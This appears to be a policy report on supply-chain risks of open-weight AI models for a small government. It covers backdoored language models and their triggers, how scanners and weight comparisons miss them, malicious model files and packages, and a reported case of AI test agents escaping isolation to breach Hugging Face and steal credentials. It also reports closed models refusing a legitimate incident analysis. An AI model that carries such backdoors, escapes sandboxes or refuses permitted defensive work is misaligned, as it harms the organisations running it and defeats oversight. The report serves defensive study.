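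Better-designed tests can raise p considerably for some triggers. If a backdoor depends on a future date, tests run before then can find it only if the testers change the date the model sees. If it depends on the length of the input, a few long conversations may be enough. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a length-triggered backdoor built by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. In one demonstration, once a conversation had passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email the conversation history to an outsider in 75% of trials. The chance that ten independent conversations of that length would all miss this behaviour is about one in a million (0.25¹⁰), provided the test system offers an email tool and somebody checks what the model tries to do with it.

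An auditor may also trigger a backdoor without noticing. Paxton-Fear's model wrote working code with a security flaw, and a tester who checked only whether the code ran would have marked it correct.

### What detection methods add

An auditor can look inside the weights for signs of tampering instead of guessing triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research on properties that backdoors in language models share, as groundwork for a scanner that could check many open-weight models. But such a scanner can look only for properties its makers know about, and other Microsoft researchers later built a very small backdoor.

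The researchers called this technique Lazarus. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), they altered fewer than ten dormant neurons, components of the model that rarely become active, without retraining the model. The altered neurons detected the trigger and caused the model to produce the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date was enough to make an agent download and run hostile code during a routine task.

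Advanced AI agents could spot these changes when the researchers asked them to inspect the weights. But reliable detection requires subtracting the original weights from the altered ones and examining the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a Lazarus-type backdoor makes large changes in a few places. Even so, no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe, according to Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers.

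The comparison would probably work less well on ProjectDiscovery's model, because the company planted its backdoor by fine-tuning, which may change a model in ways that look like legitimate fine-tuning. An auditor who compared the student's regional-language model with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B would see many differences, nearly all of them intended results of the training. The comparison would also miss any backdoor that was already in the original.

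*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives some grounds for optimism, reporting that crude methods of planting backdoors often damaged the test models. The backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak, or talk out of their refusals, and an ordinary safety test could detect that. ProjectDiscovery's models may have had similar defects, since their near-perfect scores on clean requests measure tool use. Finding the trigger, however, was hard even in the simple test models, and knowing which pattern in a model's internal numbers corresponded to the attacker's aim did not help. An auditor might therefore establish that something is wrong with a model without being able to identify what triggers it.

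Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. The backdoor triggered by input length still succeeded about 40% of the time after the researchers substantially retrained the model on an unrelated task. All three defences they tried failed or caught the attack only by accident. If Alibaba's model had contained such a backdoor, the student's 200,000 honest conversations might not have removed it.

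Backdoors are hard to detect in practice, and some may be impossible to detect even in principle. Origin, a security firm, cites a 2022 result by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that some machine-learning models can carry backdoors that nobody can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on cryptography and isn't specific to language models, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model like Qwen.

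### What a signature proves

Since inspection of the model settles so little, its history becomes more important. The comparison of hashes described earlier has a weakness when the developer publishes the hash on the same page as the file. An attacker who takes over the page can replace both. Cryptographic signing closes this gap:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the package and puts the hashes in a list.
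2. The developer signs the list with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
3. The ministry downloads the files, the list and the signature, and gets the developer's public key from a separate source that it trusts.
4. Software on the ministry's computer uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact list.
5. The software computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If any hash differs, the check fails.

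The list has to cover more than the weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes an attack on the chat template, a small component that formats a user's messages before they reach the model. The altered template added hidden instructions whenever the user's text contained a trigger phrase. The attacker did not change the weights, so an auditor who compared only those would have found no difference.

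A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since somebody with the private key signed them, but not that the signer was honest or competent. ProjectDiscovery could have signed its backdoored Qwen, and the signature would have passed all five steps. A developer might also sign a model without knowing that poisoned web pages had reached its training data, or an intruder might alter the weights in the developer's storage before the developer signs them.

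When a model is modified, each version needs its own signature. In the labour ministry's case, Alibaba would sign the base model, the student the fine-tuned version and the volunteers the compressed copy. The ministry could then confirm who published each file, but it would still have to decide whether to trust an anonymous student.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a system. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, recommends that organisations use one to record where their models and datasets came from. A ministry could build it up as follows:

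1. The integrator names the base model and records its version and hash.
2. Each intermediary adds its own change, such as fine-tuning or compression, with the date, the data or settings used and the hash of the new file.
3. The integrator adds everything around the model, including the chat template, the databases, the tools and the hosting company.
4. The ministry stores the inventory in a form that software can search, and requires an update whenever a component changes.

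For "CivicChat 8B", the inventory would have listed Qwen3-8B, the student and the volunteer group before any newspaper reported a problem. Inventories would be even more useful when somebody discovers a backdoor in a shared file, because the regulator in country D could search them to find all twenty modest systems that run the file instead of writing to 240 operators. But each entry is only a supplier's declaration, and a signature can establish who made it but not whether it is true. An attacker will not list the poisoned examples, and an honest intermediary may not know about them.

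### Limiting what a model can reach

Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models in October 2026. As Help Net Security reports, they advise organisations to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," they write. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk. This does not make the model safer, but it stops a later official from assuming that somebody checked.

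The provider of a closed model often adds filters and monitors use, while an open-weight model may come without either. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommend several layers of controls around an open-weight model, including input and output filters, access restrictions, limits on the number of requests, and human oversight. An organisation can update these controls faster than a developer can retrain and redistribute a model. The companies also advise watching for new versions, newly reported weaknesses and changes to the sites that distribute the model. This advice suits a company with a security department, but a ministry with two IT technicians would have to choose which measures to adopt.

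When Microsoft's security researchers presented Lazarus in November, they recommended more specific measures, none of which depends on finding the backdoor. They advised organisations to give an agent only the permissions it needs, restrict the outside addresses it can contact, and run any code it writes in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from the organisation's other systems. They also recommended that a person approve actions with serious effects, such as running commands or changing permissions.

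In ProjectDiscovery's attack, the model had to run a command, download a program, read the credentials and send them out. A sandbox without the credentials would have left the program with nothing useful to steal, and a firewall that allowed only approved addresses could have blocked the transfer. But the researchers kept their program on GitHub, which many software teams allow by default. A firewall that allowed all of GitHub would have let the download through and would have had to block the later transfer to the collecting server.

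The clinics' assistant in country D needs to read only one patient's record at a time and does not need to send email or run commands. If the integrator enforces those limits in the database and the network, a triggered backdoor cannot send 10,000 records abroad. Instructions to the model would not be enough, since a backdoored model may ignore them. A firewall at the clinic cannot control what a foreign host does with the questions it receives.

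These limits do not help when the answer itself is harmful. A backdoored assistant could recommend a dangerous dose for patients with a certain surname, or write flawed code that a programmer installs elsewhere. The main defence is human review, which works only if the reviewer knows enough to recognise a bad answer and has time to read it.

A shared set of tests may save regulators some of the remaining work, since they could use it instead of designing their own. In December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench on GitHub, having developed it with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, it combines shared definitions of risks with evaluations and extra training to correct weaknesses. However, an attacker can also download the tests and make sure that a backdoored model passes them before uploading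 it.

### Demonstrations and known attacks

Researchers created all the backdoored models described above for their own experiments. Microsoft said in November that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Attackers have planted backdoors in software that people use with AI models, as Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports, but they used ordinary malicious code rather than altered weights.

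This evidence includes no confirmed case, but that is only mildly reassuring. A backdoor does nothing visible until its trigger appears, and a victim may blame the resulting leak on a stolen password. However, attackers who can steal the password have little need for a poisoned model. The experiments show that the attack takes few resources and works in an unprotected system, but they cannot show how often anyone attempts it.

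Suspicious behaviour is also hard to interpret. After one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point describes replaying that moment 64 times. For an investigator to repeat an incident this way, a ministry has to keep the agent's instructions, its inputs and the exact version of the model.

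### Who can do which checks

A ministry's IT staff can do much of the useful work, provided that suppliers give them the necessary files and records:

| Check or control | Who can do it | What it can establish or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify hashes and signatures | IT staff | Changes to the files since signing | A dishonest, careless or compromised signer |
| Keep a bill of materials | IT and purchasing staff, with the integrator | Which systems share a component | False or missing entries |
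| Limit permissions and outgoing traffic | IT staff, with the integrator | Theft and damage through blocked routes | Harmful answers, and misuse of permitted routes |
| Test with long inputs and changed dates | IT staff, with a prepared set of tests | Some predictable triggers | Rare phrases |
| Compare weights with the original | A laboratory or an experienced specialist | Small, concentrated edits | Backdoors in the original, and probably many planted by fine-tuning |
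| Scan for backdoors or search for triggers | A laboratory | Some known types | New types and well-hidden triggers |

Governments can share the results of a laboratory's weight comparison, but each clinic or data centre needs its own network limits. Setting these up requires skills that IT departments already use to protect other software.

Checking files also takes far less time than a full audit. If a technician needs half an hour to verify the signature and hashes for one version of a system, all 960 versions in country D would take 480 hours. That is 12 person-weeks at 40 hours a week, or under 4% of the office's 336. The estimate assumes that every file has a signature and that the host provides it. A technician checking a compressed copy of a student's derivative may have nothing to compare it with, and would then add the copy to the list of open risks.

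## Malicious files and packages on model-sharing sites

Ordinary malicious code in a model download is simpler for an attacker than a backdoor in the weights because it needs no trigger. It can run as soon as someone opens the file, with that person's permissions, and the model may still work perfectly.

### How opening a file can run code

For years, many developers stored model weights, which are numbers, in pickle, the built-in storage format of Python, the programming language of most AI software. Pickle can save almost anything in a running program because a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what was saved. The computer that loads the file carries out those instructions in order. Some of them call functions, or ready-made pieces of code, by name. A function might normally arrange numbers in a table, but in a malicious file it might run any command the attacker chose, before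 the user has asked the model anything.

Hugging Face developed Safetensors as a safer alternative format that has no place for instructions. The file starts with a short index that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is numbers. The loading program copies these numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. A flaw in the loading program could still let an attacker in, as could a flaw in a program that opens photographs.

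A model's page on a hub usually holds more than weights, so a safe format for the weights covers only part of the download:

| Part of the download | Can it run code? |
|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | Yes, when a program loads them |
| Weights in safetensors format | No, unless the loading program has a flaw |
| Chat template | Only in a limited template language, if the program confines it properly |
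| Python scripts | Yes, when the user runs them or allows the loading program to |

Since early 2025, PyTorch, the most common Python library for running models, has by default allowed only approved functions when loading a pickle file. This blocks the simplest attacks, but not for organisations that run an older version or have switched the protection off.

Hubs also scan uploads. An antivirus program compares files with known malware, and a pickle scanner lists the functions a file would call, without running it, and flags the dangerous ones. An attacker can get past a pickle scanner by using a harmful function that isn't on its list of dangerous functions. If the scanner can't process broken files, an attacker can also use a file that runs its malicious code before the point where it breaks. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, warn against treating a hub's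 scan as a guarantee of safety.

Scanners raise false alarms because honest developers also sometimes use unusual functions. Suppose 50 of 100,000 uploaded files are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless files. It raises about 1,045 alarms, of which 45 are real, and misses five malicious files. Checking each alarm for 15 minutes would take one person six and a half working weeks. A small regulator scanning a whole hub itself would soon stop reading the results, but if it scanned only the models in use in its country, say a hundred, it would have about one alarm to check.

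### A fake OpenAI release

On 7 May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer identified a Hugging Face upload as malicious (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The uploader imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download everything and run a script.

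The script began with decoy code that looked like ordinary model loading. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, using a function whose name suggested that it checked the file's integrity. On Windows, the command led, in several steps, to a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and server keys. On other systems, the attack failed without a visible error.

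As in ProjectDiscovery's experiment, the attacker could replace the harmful program without changing the upload, so neither scanning the upload nor comparing hashes would have revealed the swap.

The upload reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the upload after HiddenLayer reported it. The number of victims is unknown, and HiddenLayer names none, so the case is good evidence of how such an attack works but not of how much harm it did. It is also a reason not to treat popularity on a hub as a sign of safety.

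HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six uploads from another account. They were dated 24 April and had been on the site for about two weeks. Their names included Qwen, DeepSeek and GGUF, the format for inexpensive hardware, and would have attracted people looking for a compressed copy of a well-known model.

HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it. Stolen browser sessions can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step. A clerk who tried the fake filter on an office computer could therefore have given an outsider access to a ministry's email, even if the ministry had never adopted the model.

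### A poisoned package

A deployer can check every model file and still install malicious software alongside them. LiteLLM is a package that lets developers send requests to many models through one interface. It had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). Developers install it from PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, where attackers published two malicious versions under LiteLLM's real name on 24 March 2026.

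The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, probably got in through Trivy, a program that developers use to scan their software for weaknesses. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that began five days earlier, when the group compromised Trivy. According to Integrity360, a security firm, the attackers then used a stolen PyPI credential to publish the two versions.

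The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud accounts and server keys. OpenSourceMalware, one of several groups that found it independently, reports that it ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. In country D, the integrator might use such a package to connect the clinics' assistant to the hosted model. The attackers could then have stolen the password to the patient database, even though the model's weights still matched their published hash.

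According to Integrity360's timeline, the first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared at 10:39 and was discovered at 11:48, after a mistake in the malware crashed a researcher's computer. At the package's average rate, people and automatic systems would have downloaded LiteLLM about 150,000 times in those 69 minutes. The number of infected machines was probably well below that, because careful developers specify which version to install and many downloads would have been of older versions. If the attackers had tested their code better, the discovery might have taken much longer.

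### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test, and went to get them. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to a count by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models (Washington Examiner, 2026).

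The agents uploaded datasets that Hugging Face's software processed automatically. The contents made the software reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. Pickle files have much the same weakness, but in this case the computer opening the file belonged to Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the intrusion extended beyond these datasets, since the agents also reached an internal database and a stored secret containing 136 keys.

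Nobody has found that the agents altered a hosted model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company found its published software packages clean. But the agents obtained permission to change some things. OpenAI acknowledges that they modified one private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, though it never reached the software in use. The finding that the models are intact is probably right, though it comes from the breached company, which had help from outside specialists. A ministry that had recorded the hashes of its files in June could confirm the finding for its own models in a few minutes.

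According to OpenAI's report, one agent also found the credentials of 14 ordinary users in a public dataset on Hugging Face and confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform. Someone with the credential of a volunteer group that compresses models might be able to replace the group's files under its real name without breaking into Hugging Face itself.

Hugging Face also used AI to investigate the attack. It first tried leading closed models, but their providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own servers. Investigators used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days and to decipher most of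 the commands that the agents had encrypted. Running the model on its own servers also let the company analyze the logs without sending the stolen credentials in them to an outside provider.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. This advice suits the company's business, which rests on open models, but the difficulty it ran into was real. Hugging Face adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on closed models.

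The breach showed how much the hub's users depend on one company's security, although it did not harm them through altered models. An intruder who could change the files, hashes and ancestry records together might replace a popular model and leave users with nothing on the site to compare it with. A long shutdown would disrupt some systems because they download their model each time they start, and Country D could do nothing to speed up the repair.

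### Cheap precautions for a small state

A government can restrict model files to formats that store only numbers. A single clause in new contracts can require this. For an older model in pickle format, a technician has to load the file on an isolated computer and save it as safetensors, which takes perhaps an hour or two. The clause should also forbid staff from running scripts from a model's page unless someone competent has read them, since a rule about weights alone would not have stopped the fake OpenAI release. Neither rule would have stopped the LiteLLM attack, and a backdoor in the weights survives conversion.

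A national or sectoral mirror is a server from which public bodies download files that somebody has already checked. Suppose the 240 systems in country D use 100 different models with an average size of 16 gigabytes. The models would take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, though a few of the largest models would need several more disks. If a technician spends half a day on each model, confirming its origin, converting the format and removing scripts, the first round takes ten person-weeks. Spending one day a week on updates and software packages for the rest of the year adds more than eight person-weeks. The first-year total is about 18 person-weeks, or 5.5% of the office's 336. Neighbouring countries could share the work.

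The mirror could also hold back new versions for a week. This delay would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM and the fake OpenAI release, but perhaps not the six related uploads, which stayed up longer. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, because attackers can exploit a known weakness while the fix is delayed.

Attackers can also target the mirror itself. The OpenAI agents reached the internet through Artifactory, which stores copies of software packages so that computers inside a closed network don't have to contact the public stores. They also made it store one of their own files under a trusted file's name, although OpenAI found no sign that any of its systems ran that file. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents' use of Artifactory on 27 June, and that staff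 let the test continue. If a country sets up a mirror and then neglects it, all its ministries could share one weak point. A mirror also has no control over where a foreign host gets its files.

Vulnerability notices cost almost nothing to receive. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), for example, comes from a free public monitor of AI incidents, though AI generated the summary and the OECD does not present it as an official view. The work lies in finding out who is affected. If an official telephoned the operators of all 240 systems and spent 20 minutes on each, one notice would take two working weeks. Searching up-to-date bills of materials instead would take minutes.

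Even a prompt notice usually comes too late to prevent the theft of passwords, but it can still limit what the thief does with them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports advice from Sonatype, a software security company, to remove the package, replace every credential it might have exposed, and in many cases rebuild the system from a clean copy. The mirror could also supply that clean copy, without which a ministry would have to start from nothing.

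This work fits naturally with the national computer emergency response team, the office many governments already have for handling cyberattacks. Some of these bodies have started doing it. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) issued a warning about LiteLLM on 25 March, one day after the attack. Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

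Adding AI packages and model files to such a team's duties might take one person part of the week. Preparing an open-weight model to analyse attack logs would cost more, because a model as large as GLM-5.2 needs several expensive graphics cards. The team could rent them, but it would then send the logs, and any passwords in them, to an outside company. A smaller model on the team's own computer would keep the logs in-house but miss more. The team also depends on victims to report attacks, and a ministry that fears embarrassment may not do so unless the law requires it.

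## Kimi K3 and the release of weights that cannot be recalled

A backdoor harms the people who run the altered model. But attackers can also use an open-weight model with no backdoor to break into organisations that have never downloaded one, and checking model files does not protect those organisations. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, brought this problem to governments' attention in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the business magazine The Wire China. Moonshot released it on 16 July, and within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a well-known coding leaderboard, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot said it would publish the weights by 27 July.

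### Who can run K3

K3 has 350 times as many weights as the Qwen model behind the labour ministry's chatbot. Compressed to four bits per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, and an operator would need 18 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Servers usually take eight such cards, so the operator would need three servers. At two bytes per weight, K3 would need 70 cards. Cards with more memory reduce the number, but each one costs more.

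Chinese developers often save computation with a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each piece of text, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. The server must still keep the whole model in memory, so the design makes answers cheaper but doesn't much reduce the hardware needed.

Most users will therefore rent access to K3. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026). At those prices, a question with 2,000 tokens of background and a 500-token answer costs 1.35 cents. Dias puts a month's rent for the strongest GPU option on Google's cloud at $64,000, which would pay for about 4.7 million such answers. A single rented machine might also be too small to run K3.

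Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to K3 on its own terms. Chinese models already reach foreign customers through other companies' clouds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Z.ai offers its models on Amazon Web Services. A small firm or a criminal in country D can therefore use a model that the country's government could not afford to run. A commercial host can at least keep logs and close the criminal's account, but no outsider can do either when a group runs the model on its own chips.

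### The British and American tests

A week after the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gives results from two tests of K3's hacking ability.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 vulnerabilities from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and earns credit for reaching milestones. Crashing the software is an early milestone, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

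The other test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
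|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Vulnerabilities turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on the range | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the range | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was well behind the frontier US models but did better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model on such tests.

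UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a run of this length at about $85 for two earlier Anthropic models. If K3 costs about the same, 22 attempts would cost less than $1,900.

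A well-defended organisation would be harder to attack than the range, which has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The range's builders also made sure that it can be completed. A bank's security team would probably notice 21 failed attacks long before the successful one, but the failures might go unnoticed in a ministry where nobody reads the logs. The range may therefore resemble country D's networks more closely than a large bank's.

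The table also makes the gap look wider than it is for an ordinary criminal. The institutes tested the American models with their protective filters off to measure their full ability, but the public gets these models with the filters on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

The institutes call the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that K3 also broke out of an AISI test environment, although it did not try to enter other organisations' websites.

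### Why Moonshot cannot take K3 back

Because every request to a closed model goes through its developer's servers, the developer can keep logs, use a second model (a classifier) to flag dangerous requests, ban a customer, replace the model overnight or switch it off. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported their accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

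The developer loses this control once it publishes the weights. Requests go to whichever machine runs a copy, so the developer never sees them, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a corrected version, but existing copies will still work as before. Removing the model's page from a hub stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible when a model has dangerous capabilities.

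In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose ability to carry out attacks it had reduced, according to Ding and Anderson. Moonshot can move customers of its paid service to the new model, but anyone who saved K3's weights still has a model with the abilities that the institutes measured in July.

Honest users also benefit from weights that cannot be recalled. As AISI notes, a provider cannot alter or discontinue a model that runs on someone else's computer. If a ministry audits such a model in March and keeps the same weights, its findings about them still hold in December, whereas a closed model may have changed several times by then.

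### What a lag of four to seven months means

AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. It tested models on 70 short tasks, which covered skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, and on cyber ranges. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the ranges. That gives a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

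The ranges are weaker evidence because AISI has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The estimate covers only cyber ability and does not include K3.

In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach similar ability between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. In July, K3 was still far below that level. If Chinese developers keep reducing the offensive abilities of their new models, the lag on tests of those abilities could grow again.

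AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. Many poorer countries would benefit less from this time. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work. A ministry without such access may have to wait for an open-weight model of the same strength, which attackers would get on the same day.

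Country D's government cannot fix this with a rule of its own. If it banned K3, the country's hospitals and software companies would probably obey, but a criminal group abroad would have no reason to. Such groups already use open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

### The dispute over limits

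The best argument for limiting the release of weights is that a developer who holds back a safe model can still release it later, but one who publishes a dangerous model cannot recall it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore proposes tiers of release, in which a developer would publish weights only if it had credible evidence that it could control the risks. The paper questions whether licence terms are an adequate substitute, citing reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though Meta's licence forbade it.

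Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thinks they are at least as likely to make the work harder, CBS News reports. There is some support for his view, since a developer can add a new safeguard on its own servers for every customer at once, while a safeguard for an open model protects only against people who choose to install it.

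Amodei was responding to a letter that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had published days earlier in July 2026. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Their best argument is that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect attacks and rehearse their response. The investigators at Hugging Face, for example, turned to an open model when closed ones blocked their requests. The companies also argued that openness allows more people to find and fix vulnerabilities.

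Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in its outcome. Anthropic's closed models compete with K3, NVIDIA makes the chips that open models run on, and Google and Microsoft rent out computers. Their arguments may still be right, but governments should weigh them against independent tests.

A limit would also have to be enforceable. An opinion column in Semafor, a news site, argued that trying to enforce a ban on Chinese open models would be futile and that governments should prepare for powerful models without guardrails. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, disagrees. He opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He thinks attackers would have to get such models from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud, and that American law can reach both. He concedes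 that it cannot easily reach companies and data centres abroad, and hopes that cooperation with China would close that gap.

MacCarthy's argument is stronger for K3 than for most open models. A group that needs 18 or more expensive graphics cards will often have to rent them from a provider that can ask questions, whereas a model with 8 billion weights fits on a laptop, where no cloud company would notice it. But MacCarthy understates how easily files travel, since K3's 1.4 terabytes fit on one ordinary disk. A limit would be far more effective if imposed before publication than afterwards, and only the country where the developer works can readily do that.

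Open weights probably help a capable defender more than a weak one. Hugging Face had the engineers and servers to run a large model itself. A ministry with two IT technicians can download the same model and get little protection from it, while an attacker needs only one person who knows how to use it.

### The "Open-Weight Paradox"

Some critics argue that limiting open weights would make AI less safe, particularly in poorer countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest version of this case. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that most countries cannot train an advanced model. Open weights let them adapt one to their own needs and run a smaller version on ordinary servers. If rich countries restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign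 clouds, and turn to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of how AI is used, and the risk might not fall in proportion.

His evidence for the move into hiding is indirect. He describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that export controls create a black market in hardware, but not how many people would seek out a forbidden model or whether they would do more harm with it. He also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey covers tools banned by employers rather than models restricted by a state, and the figure does not separate suspected use from use supported by evidence.

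Even when a hospital legally runs an open model on its own server, the state usually can't see that use. A restriction would therefore reduce visibility mainly where honest organisations now tell a regulator what they run, or use a host that keeps records, and would stop doing so. That loss could be serious in a country with a working register of AI systems, but most governments don't have one.

The argument about dependence is more convincing, at least for small models. A clinic that can no longer download a new 8-billion-weight model would have to keep using an old one or send its patients' questions to an online service. Most clinics and ministries would depend on a provider to run K3, because they would have to rent the hardware. Open weights would still let them switch hosts without changing the model, which gives them some bargaining power over price and conditions.

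Gomes wants any release to come with controls. He proposes building safeguards into the chips themselves, including attestation, a way to prove what the hardware is running. An international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee them. He acknowledges that older hardware and the scale of the task would be obstacles. A country that makes no chips could not start such a plan, though it could support one.

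### Washington and Beijing up to December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had imposed a general ban on publishing weights, but both had taken steps that could affect the models that come after K3.

In July a White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned NVIDIA chips and by training it on American models' answers, a method called distillation. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. Some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in response. According to MacCarthy, an industry campaign opposed the idea, and the government's new voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

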